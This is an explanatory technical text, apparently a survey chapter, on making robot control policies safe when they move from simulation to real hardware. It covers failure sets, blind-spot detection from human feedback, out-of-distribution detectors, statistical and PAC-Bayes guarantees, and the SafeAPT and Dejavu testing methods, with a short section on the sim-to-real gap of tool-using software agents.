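A wider margin for motion error only changes where the robot brakes for the wall. If the filter allows for both a dusty floor and late brakes, as in the previous section, the robot needs 1.2 m to coast for one step and stop, so it would start braking about 3 m past the door. The designer could instead allow for sensor error, but the allowance would have to be at least 4.25 m, because the door is that much closer than the reading. With that allowance, the robot couldn't move at all in a room 4 m long. Adding a second sensor that uses sound would work better, because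 glass reflects sound.

Perfect sensors don't help if the harm is missing from the failure set. Suppose the robot is bringing an open mug of hot tea to someone in a chair, and the failure set contains only collisions. Full braking at 4 m/s² is then a safe action in every recoverable state. But when the robot brakes at a rate a, the surface of the tea tilts with a slope of a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². In a mug 8 cm wide, the tea rises at the front by 4 × a/g centimetres, or 1.6 cm under full braking. If the tea was 1 cm below the rim, it spills forwards onto the person, although the robot never touches them. (Sloshing, which this calculation ignores, could make the spill worse.)

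If the filter intervenes by braking fully, a wider margin makes it intervene more often and may cause more spills. The designer has to add spills to the failure set, which limits braking with a full mug to about 2.45 m/s² and lengthens the stopping distance at 2 m/s from 0.5 m to 0.82 m. A robot moving at that speed 0.75 m from the wall can stop safely with an empty mug but not with a full one, so the filter also needs the mug's fill level as an input. A limit on contact force would not catch the spill either, because tea can scald someone while exerting almost no force. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes a test of this kind that fails a robot if the force exceeds 30 newtons for three steps in a row.

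Engineers often hang a humanoid robot from a hoist while they set it up, a situation absent from training. If someone starts the walking policy while the robot's feet are off the floor, pushing with a leg moves only the leg, whereas in every simulated run it moved the body. A simple policy might shift the ankle's target angle by 0.02 radians per step for as long as the body leans. This soon brings the body upright on the floor, but on the hoist the body keeps leaning, so at 50 steps a second the target moves by 0.5 radians in half a second. A real policy corrects many joints at once, and the limbs could swing hard enough to injure someone nearby.

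The premise that the model covers the real motion is false here too, but training with more values for friction or motor strength would not help, because every simulation would still have a floor under the robot. A failure set that lists only falls would not exclude the thrashing, since the hoist holds the robot up. A fallback policy that makes the robot kneel also needs a floor. Cutting the power can make a standing humanoid fall, but on a hoist it would be the safer choice. An engineer who foresees the problem can prevent it with a start-up check. A 66 kg humanoid presses on the floor with about 650 newtons, so the software could block the walking policy from starting unless foot sensors measure most of that load.

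Videos of humanoids thrashing or falling have spread widely since 2025, but footage alone rarely establishes the cause. A robot that flails on a hoist may be running a walking policy, but a faulty joint sensor or a mistaken command could cause similar movements. Telling these causes apart would require a record of which policy was running, its observations and its commands. Agility Robotics' account of how Digit could fall after losing communication is more informative than a video because the company identifies the cause.

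### Learning where a policy errs from human feedback

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies policies trained in simulators that leave out something important. Its example is a driving simulator without ambulances. The policy has no way to represent an ambulance, so it can't distinguish a road with one from a road without one, and it confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over. More training in that simulator can't help. Even changing the policy afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the two situations produce the same observation but require different actions.

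They call an observation o a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces it:

B(o) = 1 if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for some real state s that produces o

Here π(o) is the policy's action, and A is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 for an acceptable one. For the wheeled robot, a 5 m reading is a blind spot if a glass door and an open corridor both produce it.

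The method learns the probability that each observation is a blind spot, so the robot can ask for help when that probability is high. It learns from a helper who knows the real state. The helper can watch the policy and correct its unacceptable actions, or demonstrate the task while the software records where the policy would have acted differently.

Both kinds of feedback are hard to interpret. A single unacceptable action proves that an observation is a blind spot, but acceptable actions can never rule it out. If one in ten of the real situations behind an observation is dangerous, ten independent checks have a 35 per cent chance of missing the danger. Demonstrations also produce false warnings, because the helper may steer left where steering right would have been just as good.

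A majority vote over the labels would be dangerous. Robohub's *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* explains that a majority vote would label a situation near an ambulance safe if the system acted correctly there nine times out of ten. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method for combining unreliable labels. The algorithm starts by averaging the labels for each observation. It then estimates how often blind spots and safe observations each receive an "unacceptable" label, uses these rates to re-estimate which observations are blind spots, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

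A classifier then extends the results to observations that the helper never labelled. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by labelling every observation safe. The researchers therefore give it extra copies of the blind-spot examples, then adjust its threshold so that it flags a realistic share of observations. The classifier can detect blind spots only if they correlate with something the robot can observe, such as an ambulance's unusual size or bright colour, or the frame of a glass door. If the door has no visible frame, the classifier has nothing to learn from.

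### What the blind-spot experiments found

The experiments used two simple video games. A modified version of each stood in for the real world, and a computer program acted as the helper. In Catcher, the policy learned to move a paddle under falling fruit. The modified game added bad fruit that the policy could not distinguish from good fruit, and the policy lost 100 points when the paddle was directly under a bad one. In Flappy Bird, the policy learned to fly high before passing between pipes. In the modified game, it had to fly low near copper pipes, but it could not tell copper from steel.

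The policy could ask for the best action whenever the classifier flagged a blind spot. The results below are for this policy in Flappy Bird, with a lenient helper who objected only to serious mistakes.

| How the policy decided when to ask | Reward | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.7 | 100% |
| Classifier trained on corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, counting every difference as an error | −186.5 | 23% |
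| Never asked | −316.2 | 0% |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, after the helper reviewed the differences | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections, the policy closed about 58 per cent of the gap between never asking for help and always asking, although it asked at only one step in seven. But with the classifier trained on reviewed demonstrations, the policy did worse than if it had never asked. The helper had accepted the policy's actions at the start of each approach, so the policy didn't ask for help there and ended up flying high.

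Good demonstrators also avoid danger, so their recordings contain few examples of it. In Catcher, the helper moved away from bad fruit early and never showed what to do near one. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of blind spots it finds, and a perfect score is 1. With a lenient helper, classifiers trained on demonstrations scored between 0.08 and 0.27, while the one trained on corrections scored 0.64 on observations from its training data and 0.52 on new ones.

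*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, found that corrections have a similar weakness. The helper steered the policy away before it reached the most dangerous states, so the classifier had little information about those states if a later game started near them.

This version also tested a helper who chose acceptable actions instead of the best ones. The algorithm's accuracy at labelling blind spots in Catcher rose from 48 to 93 per cent, because the more varied demonstrations made blind spots easier to separate from safe observations. But the policy asked for help about half as often and the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7, so better labels did not produce safer play. These tests used 50,000 labels, which would take a person almost 14 hours at one label a second.

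### When the helper has blind spots too

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) dropped the assumption that the human helper is always right. In its simulated motorway, the policy had never encountered ambulances, and the simulated human drove badly near trucks. The software first looked for features that helped predict the human's actions but that the policy had learned to ignore, such as the position of an ambulance. It then trained one classifier for the policy's blind spots and one for the human's, and gave control to whichever was less likely to be in a blind spot. This method earned almost as much reward as a hand-off rule trained directly in the target environment.

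The method can recover information that the policy ignores, but not information that the sensors never collect. In the researchers' example, a detector recognises 30 per cent of ambulances, so the robot could hand over control for those but would still miss the rest. The researchers also leave out situations that both the policy and the human misjudge. These may include glass doors, since people walk into them too.

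Later work often uses human feedback to change the robot's behaviour directly. Kim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues that trained a second policy on human corrections to adjust the first policy's actions and reduce the sim-to-real gap. This can correct a motion that is consistently slightly off. It is less useful for a glass door that looks like open space, because the second policy would receive the same observation at the door as in an open corridor but would have to brake only at the door. In other methods they describe, the robot asks for help when it meets an unfamiliar state, when it estimates that the task is risky, or when a vision-language-action model is uncertain about its next action.

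### Detectors of unfamiliar situations

A detector of unfamiliar situations calculates a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The score may measure how far the observation is from the training data, how much several networks disagree, or how widely the policy's proposed actions vary. Kim and colleagues report that two recent detectors, FAIL-Detect and FIPER, gave earlier and more accurate alarms than the methods they were compared with. Both use thresholds calibrated on data.

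A detector trained offline has omissions of its own, and how serious they are depends on the hazard. If it receives joint angles and motor loads, it has a good chance of detecting the humanoid on the hoist, because the robot's legs move without carrying any weight. But if the glass door and an open corridor produce exactly the same observation, any score calculated from that observation is also the same. The detector must then raise an alarm in both places or in neither, however well it was trained.

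The spilled tea may not trigger an alarm either. The training data could contain thousands of mugs, people and sudden stops, so the scene might include nothing unfamiliar. The robot would be doing something ordinary that nobody had listed as harmful.

The same limits apply to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, which treats disagreement between networks as a sign of danger. This can help with a hazard that no recording contains, provided it looks unlike the recordings. But if a clear view always meant open space in the recordings, the networks may all predict that the way through the glass is free. Ramakrishnan and colleagues similarly warn that when a policy's representation of the world is incomplete, its uncertainty estimates can be misleading, and it may make mistakes where it is most confident.

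Detectors can also react to differences that don't matter. In the simulated motorway of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the trees were green during training and red afterwards. When the software used every available feature, it treated the red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control. The researchers therefore expect ordinary outlier detection to produce many false alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem when hazards are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 states are dangerous, and a detector flags 90 per cent of dangerous states and 5 per cent of safe ones. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty will be correct. An operator who has to respond to every alarm may soon stop paying attention. If the designer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector will miss more dangerous states.

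An alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to stop. Kim and colleagues describe studies that report the average alarm time in failed runs, which can hide alarms that come too late. Suppose the wheeled robot is warned 1 s before impact in one run and 0.2 s before impact in another. The average is 0.6 s, longer than the 0.5 s it needs to stop from 2 m/s, but the robot still crashes in the second run. Asking a person takes even longer, so the robot would have to start braking before the answer arrived.

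Detectors don't add harms to the failure set, but some newer filters are designed to. Kim and colleagues describe filters that recognise objects in a scene and limit the robot's motion accordingly. Such a filter might recognise the hot tea and the person and make the robot brake gently. It would still depend on the recognition model to identify the mug and recognise that its contents could scald someone. According to the survey, absolute guarantees remain difficult for these filters, and most of the evidence that they work comes from experiments.

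### Why evidence from simulation may not hold on hardware

Kim and colleagues distinguish safety claims by the evidence behind them. A formal proof holds within an explicit model, and a statistical bound holds under stated assumptions about the data. An experiment shows only what happened in the situations tested. All three kinds of claim can be correct in simulation but no longer apply on the real robot, because its surroundings differ from the model, the data or the test scenes.

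A claim may also cover only part of the system. According to the survey, a simulator can show that a plan is executable without showing that the robot will carry it out safely, because the robot's perception or policy may drift from the plan's assumptions. A formally verified plan does not guarantee safe contact either. Tests of a robot in operation give more direct evidence of physical safety, but their results often apply only to one robot body and one set of sensors. A filter that has stopped a robot at a hundred walls with one depth camera may need new tests with another camera, even if the filter's code is unchanged.

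The usual measures of success can hide these problems. Kim and colleagues note that a robot can finish its task after near misses or excessive force, or fail it safely by stopping early. They also count robustness as evidence of safety only if the test connects it to a hazard. For example, a test might show that the tea-carrying robot still reaches the chair when the mug is 20 per cent heavier, but this is evidence about spills only if someone also measures how much tea is left in the mug.

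Some benchmarks now test for such hazards directly. HazardArena, one of the benchmarks in the survey, pairs each safe scene with a matching unsafe one. It shows that vision-language-action models can move towards a hazard even when they rarely complete the dangerous task, so a low success rate in the unsafe scenes doesn't prove that a model avoids danger. The results also depend on which hazards the designers included.

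### Software agents

Similar problems affect software agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents in robotics terms. The tools form the agent's action space, and the sim-to-real gap is the agent's score in testing minus its score in real use. A list of permitted tool calls then serves as the safe action set.

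Checking only a tool's name against a list of permitted tools can allow a faulty call. The paper cites tests in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 per cent with English requests to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered values in the user's language where the tool expected English.

The tool's response can also differ between training and deployment. Liu and colleagues point out that agents often train with tools that succeed immediately, while real ones may time out or return incomplete data. Suppose a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent sends the payment again. An engineer can reset a test account, but a real customer has paid twice and may not get the money back. Both calls use a permitted tool with valid values, so the check would have to verify that the first payment failed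 before allowing the second.

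## Deciding whether a policy may be deployed

A robot's first run on hardware can injure someone. Testing only in simulation avoids that risk but cannot show whether the policy is safe on the real machine. Kim and colleagues warn that a policy may still avoid collisions after the transfer but leave itself less room to recover. *Physical AI* recommends that sim-to-real tests measure errors in observation, motion and actuation separately, and report how well a policy handles changes it was not calibrated for.

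Researchers have developed several ways to test a policy before it takes over a robot or during its first runs. These tests differ in who or what they put at risk and in what passing them proves.

### A stage between simulation and reality

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a middle stage, Lab, to the training of a robot that navigates buildings by camera. Lab is more realistic than the ordinary simulator used in the first stage, Sim, and safety matters more there, so the policy trains behind a shield. The shield works much like the filter in *Agile But Safe*. A backup policy takes control when the safety critic's value is too high.

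For the step from Lab to the real world, the researchers used a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). This kind of bound limits how much worse a policy can do in new environments than in those used for training. The designer trains a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. A standard form of the bound is

expected failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

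where N is the number of training environments and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. K is the KL divergence between the trained distribution and one that the designer fixed before training, so it measures how much the training environments have influenced the result.

With N = 1,000, K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.10, so a measured failure rate of 5 per cent guarantees a rate of at most 15 per cent in new environments. With only 100 training environments, the square root rises to 0.30 and the guarantee is almost useless.

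The bounds in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* guaranteed performance and safety in 70 to 90 per cent of unseen environments. A bound of 80 per cent allows failure in up to one new building in five. Hsu and colleagues also tested the two policies in ten real indoor spaces, but that is too few to check such a bound closely. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

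A PAC-Bayes bound also assumes that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. If none of the rooms in the Lab stage had a glass door, the bound does not apply to a building full of glass doors.

### Choosing among simulated policies by cautious trials

A robot can also train many policies in simulation and use a few real trials to find which of them suits the real machine. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first builds a repertoire of policies that reach different goals. For a robot arm that hits an ice-hockey puck, each policy sends the puck to a different part of the table.

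The algorithm divides the possible goals into cells, makes small random changes to existing policies, and runs every new policy in simulators with different physical parameters. A policy's safety score is its worst score across these simulators. For the puck, the score is the puck's smallest distance from the table's edge. The algorithm keeps only the highest-scoring policy in each cell.

On the real robot, two statistical models predict the reward and the safety score of every policy in the repertoire. They start from the simulated results and change after each trial. The robot may try a policy only if

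μ − κσ ≥ λ

where μ is the predicted safety score, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, λ is the lowest acceptable score, and the designer chooses κ. Among the permitted policies, the robot tries the one that promises the largest improvement in reward.

Suppose the wheeled robot must stop at least 0.1 m from the wall, and the model predicts that a policy will stop it 0.3 m away, with an uncertainty of 0.12 m. With κ = 2, the left side is 0.06 m, so the robot may not try this policy yet and first tries policies that stop it farther from the wall. If those trials reduce the uncertainty to 0.05 m and leave the prediction unchanged, the left side rises to 0.2 m and the policy becomes available. If the trials reveal a dusty floor, the prediction falls and the policy stays forbidden.

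In one simulated test, a lander had to hover 100 m above an asteroid of unknown gravity without dropping below 40 m. It hovered at about 200 m on its first trial, then progressively lower over the following trials as the model became more certain.

Kaushik and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives. One used the simulated safety scores without updating them on the real robot. Another built its repertoire in a single simulator. The third had no repertoire and adjusted the policy's parameters directly. The table gives the average number of safety violations in each experiment, which consisted of 20 trials in simulation and up to 15 on a real Kuka arm.

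| Method | Lander | Simulated reaching arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Simulated safety scores, not updated | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Repertoire from one simulator | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| No repertoire | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

The second row shows why a simulated safety score alone is not enough to justify deploying a policy. Those scores were already worst-case results across several simulators, yet the puck still came too close to the edge in most trials of the simulated hockey task.

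SafeAPT had no violations on the real arm in eight repetitions of the experiment, although the target was only 10 cm from the safety boundary. But the method only limits the probability of a violation. With κ = 2 and an accurate model, each trial has up to a 2.3 per cent chance of a violation. Over 15 independent trials, the chance of at least one could reach 29 per cent. That may be acceptable for a puck that slides too far, but not for a robot that could hit a person. The trials also have to run on the robot itself, so the first one depends almost entirely on the simulators.

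### A region checked by random sampling

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes a method that completes all its checks before the policy is deployed on the robot. The method produces a neural network and an operating region, which is a set of starting states from which the network has passed a statistical test.

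The first region is an ellipsoid that the computer calculates from a simplified linear model of the robot. The method then repeats the following steps:

1. Train the policy on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state in the region and a sequence of disturbances. The algorithm makes random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that did best in the hardest scenarios.
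2. Draw new scenarios at random and simulate them.
3. If the policy breaks a safety limit or performs below its claimed minimum in any of them, add those scenarios to the training set, train again and restart the test from zero.
4. If it passes, enlarge the region along one axis and return to the first step. If no policy passes for the larger region, go back to the last one that did and stop enlarging along that axis.

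Passing the test shows with 99 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. The simplest such test requires 459 scenarios without a failure, because a policy that failed in more than 1 per cent of scenarios would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing them all (0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099).

Curcio and colleagues tried the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor. The verified region was 6.14 times as large as the one calculated from the linear model for the cart, and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart's state contains four quantities and the quadrotor's contains 12. If the factors measure volume, which the method tries to maximise, this difference explains the gap between them, because both regions grew by an average of about 57 per cent along each axis.

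Four kinds of reinforcement learning policy, all trained with domain randomization, failed the same test. On the initial regions, their estimated failure rates were about 3 to 14 per cent for the cart and 5 to 48 per cent for the quadrotor. Their average rewards had levelled off at similar values during training, so the training curves did not show the difference.

### What the hardware tests add

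The researchers then ran the verified policies on a real cart and a real quadrotor, in still air and with a powerful fan blowing at them. They trained one version of each policy with small random errors in its observations and actions. In still air, this version brought the cart to rest in 1.2 to 1.7 s, compared with at least 14 s for the version trained without errors. The linear controller, whose region came with a mathematical proof, needed at least 19 s. With the fan on, the linear controller failed to fly the quadrotor through its course, while both neural policies completed it. The proof held for a linear model of the quadrotor, and that model did not match the real quadrotor in the fan's wind.

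Verification in simulation was not sufficient either. The researchers also tested first-stage policies, which had passed the test only for the small initial region. The cart's first-stage policy, trained without errors, failed to stabilise the pole. Neither of the quadrotor's first-stage policies completed the course in Gazebo, the more detailed simulator that Tan and colleagues also used, and one crashed. The course may have taken the drone outside the small region, or Gazebo's dynamics may have differed too much from those in the test. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region indicates that a policy is better prepared for deployment. This is plausible for two policies of the same kind, but they tested only two machines, and the hardware results measure speed and tracking error, not failure rate.

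The guarantee applies only to simulated scenarios from one chosen distribution. The test draws starting states evenly from the whole region, but a robot in use may start every job in the same corner. If all the failures lie in that corner, a policy that fails in 1 per cent of scenarios could fail in every job. The test also covers runs of a fixed length, so it would miss failures that develop later.

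The 99 per cent confidence applies to a single test, but the method tests policies one after another until one passes. If it tested 50 policies that each failed slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed by luck. A designer can prevent this by making each test stricter, but has to know how many tests there will be or divide up the permitted error in advance.

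### Judging a new policy from an old one's recordings

Tangri and Calliess developed Dejavu for the common case in which a robot already has a safe policy and an engineer wants to replace it with a better one trained in simulation. This candidate policy does not control the robot until it has passed a test that uses only recordings of the old policy controlling the real system.

The method relies on importance weights, which correct for the difference between the two policies. Suppose the wheeled robot's old policy brakes early or late with equal probability. Because the floor is sometimes dusty, late braking ends in a collision one time in five. The old policy therefore crashes in 10 per cent of runs, which just meets a cost limit of d = 0.1.

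The candidate brakes late with probability 0.6. Each recorded run with late braking gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each run with early braking gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In 1,000 recorded runs, the robot brakes late about 500 times and crashes in about 100 of those. Weighted by 1.2, these crashes count as 120, so the candidate would crash in about 12 per cent of runs, and the engineer should refuse it. This calculation doesn't need a simulator that includes dust, because the dust has already affected the recorded runs.

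When a policy makes many choices in a run, the weight of the run is the product of the weights at each step. If the candidate chooses one of two actions with probability 0.6 and the old policy chose it with probability 0.5, a run in which the old policy took that action at all 20 steps has a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A run in which it took the other action 20 times has a weight of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. The weights still average 1, but a few recorded runs can dominate the estimate. If a collision occurs in one of these runs, the estimated cost jumps, and if none does, the estimate may be much too low.

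Dejavu therefore caps the accumulated weight at e, about 2.7. For each recorded run, it calculates

X = w₀c₀ + γw₁c₁ + γ²w₂c₂ + …

where cₜ is the cost at step t, wₜ is the capped weight of all the choices up to that step, and γ is the discount factor. The sum stops after H steps. The candidate may replace the old policy if

U + γᴴc_max/(1 − γ) ≤ d

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the average of X, and c_max is the highest possible cost of one step. The second term allows for the highest possible cost after the recording ends. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 and runs of 1,000 steps, this term is only 0.004. With runs of 100 steps, it is 36.6, which is more than most useful limits, so a test on such short runs can succeed only if no costs can arise after they end.

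### Checking repeatedly without being misled

An engineer would like to check the test condition whenever new recordings arrive and stop as soon as it holds. But with an ordinary confidence bound, even an unsafe policy will look safe by chance at some point if the engineer checks often enough.

Dejavu uses a bound that stays valid however often anyone checks it. It works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

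1 + λ(m − Y)

where Y is the run's weighted cost and m is the limit, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier runs. A run with a low cost increases the capital and one with a high cost reduces it. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The candidate passes when the capital does reach 1/α.

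Even an excellent candidate needs many runs to pass, because a single run could in principle have a very high weighted cost. On one of the benchmarks, the first candidate would need more than 420 runs of 1,000 steps even if every run had zero cost. For a robot taking 50 steps a second, that would be more than two hours of recordings.

### An error budget for an unlimited series of updates

A company may update its robots for years. If every test had a 1 per cent chance of passing an unsafe policy, some unsafe policy would probably get through within the first hundred or so updates, provided that most candidates were unsafe. Dejavu instead sets one budget for all future tests and releases it in ever smaller shares:

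1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …, 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), …

These fractions never add up to more than 1. In the experiments, the budget was 0.075, so the first share was 0.0375 and the third was 0.00625. The researchers allowed another 0.025 for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. If all the assumptions hold, the probability of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most 10 per cent, over any number of updates.

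Smaller shares require only moderately more recordings, because the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α. A share one-sixth as large requires about 50% more data. Dejavu also recovers part of the budget by giving a test's share to the next test when the candidate passes. If the candidate fails, the next one can use the same recordings, because the old policy is still in use. Each share covers all the tests made against one old policy, and the method divides it among them before collecting the recordings.

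A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it produces worse candidates. A candidate whose real cost is above the limit is unlikely to pass the test, however much data is collected. If the cost is only slightly below the limit, the test may need more recordings than the engineer can collect. The method stops testing a candidate early if it seems unlikely to pass in time.

### Benchmark results

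Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. A two-legged runner had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, a small robot had to reach a goal among 16 hazard areas, and an agent had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. They also simulated the real system, which they call "production", in all three tasks. Production differed from the training simulator in ways that made the simulator too optimistic, such as stronger motors or a one-step delay.

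Dejavu kept to its 10 per cent limit on every task and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. One of these was SPiDR, which penalises disagreement among simulators. Another was a 2015 test of the same type as Dejavu, which hardly ever approved an improvement. A method that trained directly in production earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limit.

The comparison with SPiDR depends on whether the trials used to tune it are counted. SPiDR used no production data during training, while Dejavu used 9.6 million steps on the running task, or 53 hours at 50 steps a second. But the researchers had to choose the strength of SPiDR's penalty separately for each task by trying several values in production, and they did not count those trials. On a real robot, a value that was too low could have caused accidents. The two methods can also be used together, since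 Dejavu can test a candidate policy from any training method.

### When the weights exceed the cap

The proof assumes that no accumulated weight exceeds the cap of 2.7. If a candidate chooses actions with probability 0.6 where the old policy used 0.5, its weight can exceed the cap after six steps. To make this rarer, training penalises candidates for differing from the old policy, so each update can change the robot's behaviour only a little.

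The assumption still failed in the experiments. Without the cap, the weights average exactly 1, so the average of the capped weights shows how much the cap has removed. Tangri and Calliess call this average the retained mass, and it was 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 on the navigation task and 0.98 on the frozen lake.

Capping the weights makes the candidate policy look safer than it is. If a run with a weight of 38 ends in a collision, the cap reduces that weight to 2.7, about 7 per cent of its proper value. The cap affects the runs in which the old policy happened to behave most like the candidate, so it discounts the most relevant evidence.

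The paper gives an upper limit for this error. If the retained mass were 0.80 at every step of the running task, the test could underestimate the candidate's cost by as much as 20, four times the cost limit of 5. The corresponding figures are 8 for the navigation task, equal to its limit, and about 1.3 for the frozen lake, just under its limit of 1.4. The error would be this large only if the highest possible cost occurred wherever the cap removed weight. In separate test runs, the deployed policies' costs stayed within the promised 10 per cent error rate, so the actual error was probably much smaller. But a condition of the proof was not met on these tasks, so the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

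An engineer using the test on a robot could treat a retained mass well below 1 as a warning, reject the candidate policy, and train another that stays closer to the old one. Raising the cap would also reduce the error, but the test would then need more recordings.

### Actions that nobody has recorded

The old policy must have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. If it always starts braking at least 1 m from the wall, its recordings contain nothing about braking at 0.8 m, and calculating the importance weight would require dividing by zero. The old policy therefore has to vary its actions at random, and the engineer has to know the probability of each action. Many robots run deterministic policies after training, so their recordings would be unsuitable.

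Offline reinforcement learning trains policies on recordings alone. Its methods often follow a related rule and keep the new policy close to the recorded actions, because their value estimates for other actions have not been corrected by trying them. This limits how much the policy can improve. *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents a way to enforce safety separately from learning once such a policy begins to act and learn from new experience.

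A safety filter can make collecting varied recordings less risky. If the filter corrects dangerous proposals, the old policy can propose actions at random without the robot executing the worst of them. The calculation remains valid if it uses the probabilities of the proposals and treats the filter as part of the robot. The result then applies to the candidate only when it runs with the same filter.

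Dejavu's other assumptions limit where it can be used. Nobody may train or select the candidate policy on the recordings used to test it, since it could then fit random features of those recordings. The runs must be independent and start from the same distribution of states, and the real system must not change. A robot that works all day without being reset does not produce independent runs, and if its brakes have worn since last month, recordings from then would make the candidate look better than it is. Tangri and Calliess leave continuous operation and changing dynamics to future work.

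Even if every assumption holds, the test certifies only an average cost. It does not certify that every action is in the safe action set, and it misses any harm that the cost leaves out. It is less suited to replacing the filter than to showing that an update has not made a filtered robot worse.

### Formal approval

Manufacturers also have to satisfy safety standards, which are still incomplete for balancing robots. ISO's requirements are expected by mid-2028. Until then, the maker of a humanoid has to justify the robot's safe stop largely without a standard written for such machines. Makers of household humanoids will have to do so for longer, because ISO's draft covers only industrial workplaces.

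A low average cost would only weakly support that justification. If the humanoid's fallback is to sit down when someone approaches, the relevant evidence is how long it takes to sit, from the worst posture and with the weakest battery it may have, and how often it falls while sitting down. The maker would have to measure both on the real robot, with a dummy in place of the person, and repeat the measurements whenever an update changes the policy that controls the fallback.
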